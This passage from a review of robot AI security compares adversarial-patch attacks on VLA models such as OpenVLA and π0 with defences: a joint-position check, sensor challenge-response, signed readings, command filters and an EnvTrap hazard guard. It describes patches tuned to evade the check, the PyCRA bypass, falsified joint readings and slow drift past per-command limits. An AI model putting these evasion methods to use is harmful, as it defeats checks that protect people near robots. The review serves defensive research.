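The simulated tests were much larger, with 100 runs for each of LIBERO's four groups of tasks. The table gives the average task success rate across the four groups.

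| Attack | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, defence | π0, no defence | π0, defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| Patch that hides the real arm (VLA-Hijack) | 2.0% | 62.3% | 21.3% | 89.3% |
| Patch that imitates an arm (UPA-RFAS) | 0.0% | 63.0% | 76.3% | 91.5% |
| Picture of a second arm | 4.0% | 60.3% | 45.3% | 83.0% |

The second arm is the most informative of these attacks because it looks natural, so detectors that search a picture for strange patterns have little to find. On OpenVLA, the best of five such detectors scored an attacked picture higher than a clean one 78% of the time, compared with 97% for the joint check and 50% for guessing. For π0, one of the older methods detected the computed patches slightly better than the joint check did, probably because those patches looked odd.

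Wang, Xu and Li set the alarm threshold without using any attacked pictures. With OpenVLA, the check caught 97.8% of attacked pictures and raised false alarms on 1.7% of clean ones. With π0, it caught 93.8% and raised false alarms on 0.9%. A robot that checks hundreds of pictures during a task would raise several false alarms. These seem to do little harm, since a false alarm only hides part of a picture and the success rates without an attack barely changed.

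The check also raises an alarm if someone knocks the camera, because the arm no longer appears at its calculated position. An owner would want to know about that too, but the alarm alone doesn't show whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

### Patches designed to evade the check

An attacker who knows about the defence can try to compute a patch that avoids it. Wang, Xu and Li tried this in two ways, penalising the patch either for changing the robot's features or for raising the mismatch score. With a weak penalty, the patch still worked but the defence caught it. As the penalty increased, the patch became harder to detect but eventually did no more harm than random noise.

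This is better evidence than a test against old attacks alone, but both tests adapted the same original attack and used OpenVLA on simulated spatial tasks.

An attack that makes the model misplace the duck but leaves the arm's features intact could get past the check. The researchers acknowledge this, but argue that such attacks need detailed knowledge of the task and may not work on other tasks. That is a fair point, but the attacker in the bottle and tiger experiments obtained this knowledge from the start of the task. The patch in those experiments also partly targeted the named objects. Nobody has published a test of that patch against the joint check. It might still disturb the arm's features, as do some patches designed only to change the robot's movements.

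The check also assumes the joint readings are true. An intruder with root access to the robot could falsify them or switch the check off.

Yin and Zhang (2026), in *VLAGuard*, instead retrained the model's vision component to keep its attention on the gripper and the target. This method is related to the adversarial training used against lasers and ultrasound, and it adds no delay while the robot is working. Over 2,000 real trials, it raised the average success rate under patch attack from 23% to 67.4%. A customer who rents a closed model would need the supplier's help to use either this defence or the joint check, because retraining requires access to the model's weights and the joint check requires access to its internal features.

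### Random silences for sensors that send signals

Lidar, radar and ultrasonic rangefinders are active sensors, meaning they send out a signal and measure what returns. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) describes PyCRA, a scheme first published in 2015 that detects false signals by having the sensor stop sending at random moments. The returning signal should then die away, so if it continues, someone else is producing it. An attacker who tries to go silent too needs time to notice the change and switch off the equipment.

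The PyCRA paper reports tests on readers for radio tags and on magnetic sensors of the kind that measure wheel speed for a car's antilock brakes. In its simulation, a false reading from one wheel made a car skid off an icy road. PyCRA later added periods in which the sensor's signal was faint, so that an attacker would take longer to notice when it went silent.

In August 2016, Shin, Son and colleagues reported in *Sampling Race* that they had completely bypassed PyCRA. They put its detection method on a medical drop counter and defeated it with a cheap microcontroller and a few simple parts. The attack works because a digital sensor measures the returning signal only at intervals, so an attacker whose equipment reacts faster can stop transmitting before the next measurement.

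Passing such a test therefore shows only that the returning signal followed the sensor's own signal as closely as the sensor could measure. An ordinary camera sends out no signal, so it can't use this method. In the joint check, the robot's arm serves a similar purpose because it is the one thing in the picture whose true position the robot can calculate.

### What a signature on a picture proves

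Once a sensor has turned light or sound into data, a digital signature can protect that data. The device uses a secret key to compute a code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code.

*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) points out that SROS 2, the security system for the robot software ROS 2, authenticates a reading only after a program has published it, so malicious software on the robot can change the reading just before then. An attacker could, for example, forge the final picture meant to prove that a robot completed its job. The paper proposes a secure chip at the sensor that signs each reading along with a counter that only goes up. An intruder could then neither forge a reading nor pass off an old one as new.

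Apple has built a system of this kind for photographs, called Apple Reference Images. According to *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026), the camera sensor computes

σ = Sign(R ∥ h)

where R is the raw picture, h is a digital fingerprint of the time and other details of the capture, and ∥ joins the two. A second chip signs a fingerprint of σ together with information about the camera, and a signed record links both chips to the same device.

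The picture a person sees is a processed version of R, so Apple's system also has to show that the processing was faithful. A robot would need the same assurance for resizing. Otherwise, a picture could arrive with a valid signature for its full-size version but contain an instruction that appears only after the picture is shrunk.

A valid signature shows which device sent the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the scene was genuine. A camera's signature on a picture of an adversarial patch, a misleading sign or a laser stripe is just as valid. Shoukry and colleagues make the broader point that digital security can't repair a signal that an attacker altered before the sensor digitised it.

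Attestation extends the idea to software by letting a device prove which programs it started with. *An Architecture for Distributed Digital Identities in the Physical World* (2025) explains that the proof normally doesn't cover what happens in memory afterwards. An intruder could therefore exploit a memory error in a running robot, as in the attack on Unitree's G1 EDU, without invalidating the proof. Feng and colleagues describe a stronger kind of attestation that checks selected properties of a program before the robot receives a critical task.

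### Labels for who may give orders

A signed picture of the card on the kitchen shelf would still contain the instruction to put cups in the bin. In their survey, which groups attacks by trust boundary, Liu and colleagues propose labelling every piece of information with its source, its age, evidence that nobody has altered it, and a limit on what it may influence. For example, if another robot reported that a corridor was clear, the label would prevent the report from changing a shared map without independent evidence.

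The paper proposes this system but does not test it. In the experiments with false spoken alarms, labelling the words as coming from an unknown speaker helped one model but not two others. A program outside the model will probably have to enforce the limits. That is hard with a VLA, which may not give the program a plan to inspect.

Even a perfectly enforced label establishes only what a source is allowed to decide. A thermometer authorised to report the temperature can still give a wrong reading.

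### The last check before the motors

A program can also check each command just before the motors receive it, and block it if the speed, force or position is unsafe. This can work however the attacker got in. Liu and colleagues suggest running fast geometric checks on every command and having a large model review the situation less often, or when something looks unusual. For industrial robots, Feng and colleagues say that an emergency stop should not depend solely on ordinary software commands.

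Passing the check shows that a movement obeys the rules, given the program's data about the surroundings. A forged record can cause a wrong result, as with the swapped shelf and bin. The check can also miss a slow drift. Suppose it allows 2 mm of sideways movement per command, and an attack adds 1 mm to each. After 50 commands, which some arms execute in a second, the gripper is 5 cm off course even though every command passed.

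Most defence research covers this late stage. Liu and colleagues collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences published up to 15 August 2026 and noted which parts of the system each concerned. A record can count in several rows.

| Part of the system | Attack records (of 58) | Defence records (of 61) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Action commands and tools | 29 | 46 |
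| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Training data and model components | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Text and objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Networks and robot software | 6 | 2 |
| Execution and availability | 5 | 18 |
| World state | 4 | 8 |
| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

Defences understandably focus on commands, because a developer who can't fully trust a model will want a barrier between it and the motors. But such a barrier may not detect that someone has poisoned the robot's memory, and it may stop the robot too often.

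The survey's counts don't measure risk. VLAs are a popular subject, and researchers can easily test thousands of altered pictures or commands in a simulator. Attacks on a robot's long-term memory take longer to study, but products may depend heavily on that memory. The survey also counts a small simulation and a large physical trial as one record each. It covers robots run by large AI models and the systems around them, so it mostly leaves out the best-documented attacks outside the laboratory, such as false satellite positions at sea.

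### A truthful scene that makes a normal action dangerous

Suppose an owner asks a robot to clear a desk, and someone has put a heavy vase on top of a book. The robot pulls out the book and the vase falls. The camera's signature is valid, the arm's position matches the joint readings, the order came from the owner, and the movement was slow and gentle.

Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) built tests for this problem in *EnvTrap*. The attacker may only rearrange objects already in the room. Each test has three versions with the same objects and instruction. The action is harmless in the safe version, but the new arrangement in the trap makes it dangerous. In the control version, the objects have also moved, but without creating the danger, as when the vase stands beside the book. A trap had to stay stable for 30 seconds if the robot did nothing, and five volunteers had to find the arrangement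 plausible.

Five robot models, including OpenVLA and π0, caused a hazard in an average of 83.4% of simulated traps. None did so in more than 1.4% of the control scenes, so the unfamiliar arrangement alone doesn't explain the failures. The models usually took the same actions in the trap as in the safe version. People found the dangers easy to see: ten volunteers shown 30 of the scenes judged 95.7% of them correctly.

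Four of the seven kinds of trap fit the idea of rearranged objects poorly. One depends on how fast the robot carries an object, one on how deeply it grips the object, and two involve putting unsuitable material into a hot pan or a microwave. The other three clearly depend on arrangement: pulling out a support, opening a door into an object and reaching through an obstacle. Their average hazard rate is 83%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the doubtful cases.

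As a defence, the researchers trained a VLM to predict the consequences of a proposed action in the current scene. If it predicts a hazard, the system blocks the action and the robot has to plan again. In simulation, this guard cut the average hazard rate from 83.4% to 7.2%, while success in safe scenes fell from 87.1% to 82%. Each check took about a sixth of a second, which is fast enough for a model that makes a few decisions a second but too slow to check every motor command.

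The training helped the guard distinguish dangerous actions from harmless ones. With OpenVLA and π0, the trained guard let through hazards in 7.1% of traps, compared with 25.7% for an untrained version of the same VLM. Robots with the trained guard also completed more of the safe tasks (81.8%, compared with 58.6%).

The guard was less reliable on physical robots. Across three models and all seven kinds of trap, it reduced the hazard rate from 82.4% to 19.5%, with almost no loss of success in safe scenes. It did worst when the robot had to reach past an obstacle, where hazards still occurred in 35% to 50% of trials. In two new tasks devised by GPT-5, it reduced the hazard rate from 84.2% to 24.2%. However, one of these tasks, in which a door swings into an object, resembled a trap from the training data.

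The guard depends on the camera picture, so it could miss a hazard hidden from view, and a patch might mislead it as well. Liu, Lei and colleagues also don't measure how often a guarded robot completed a trap task safely, for example by lifting the vase off before moving the book. A guard that simply stopped the robot would prevent the accident but leave the desk uncleared.
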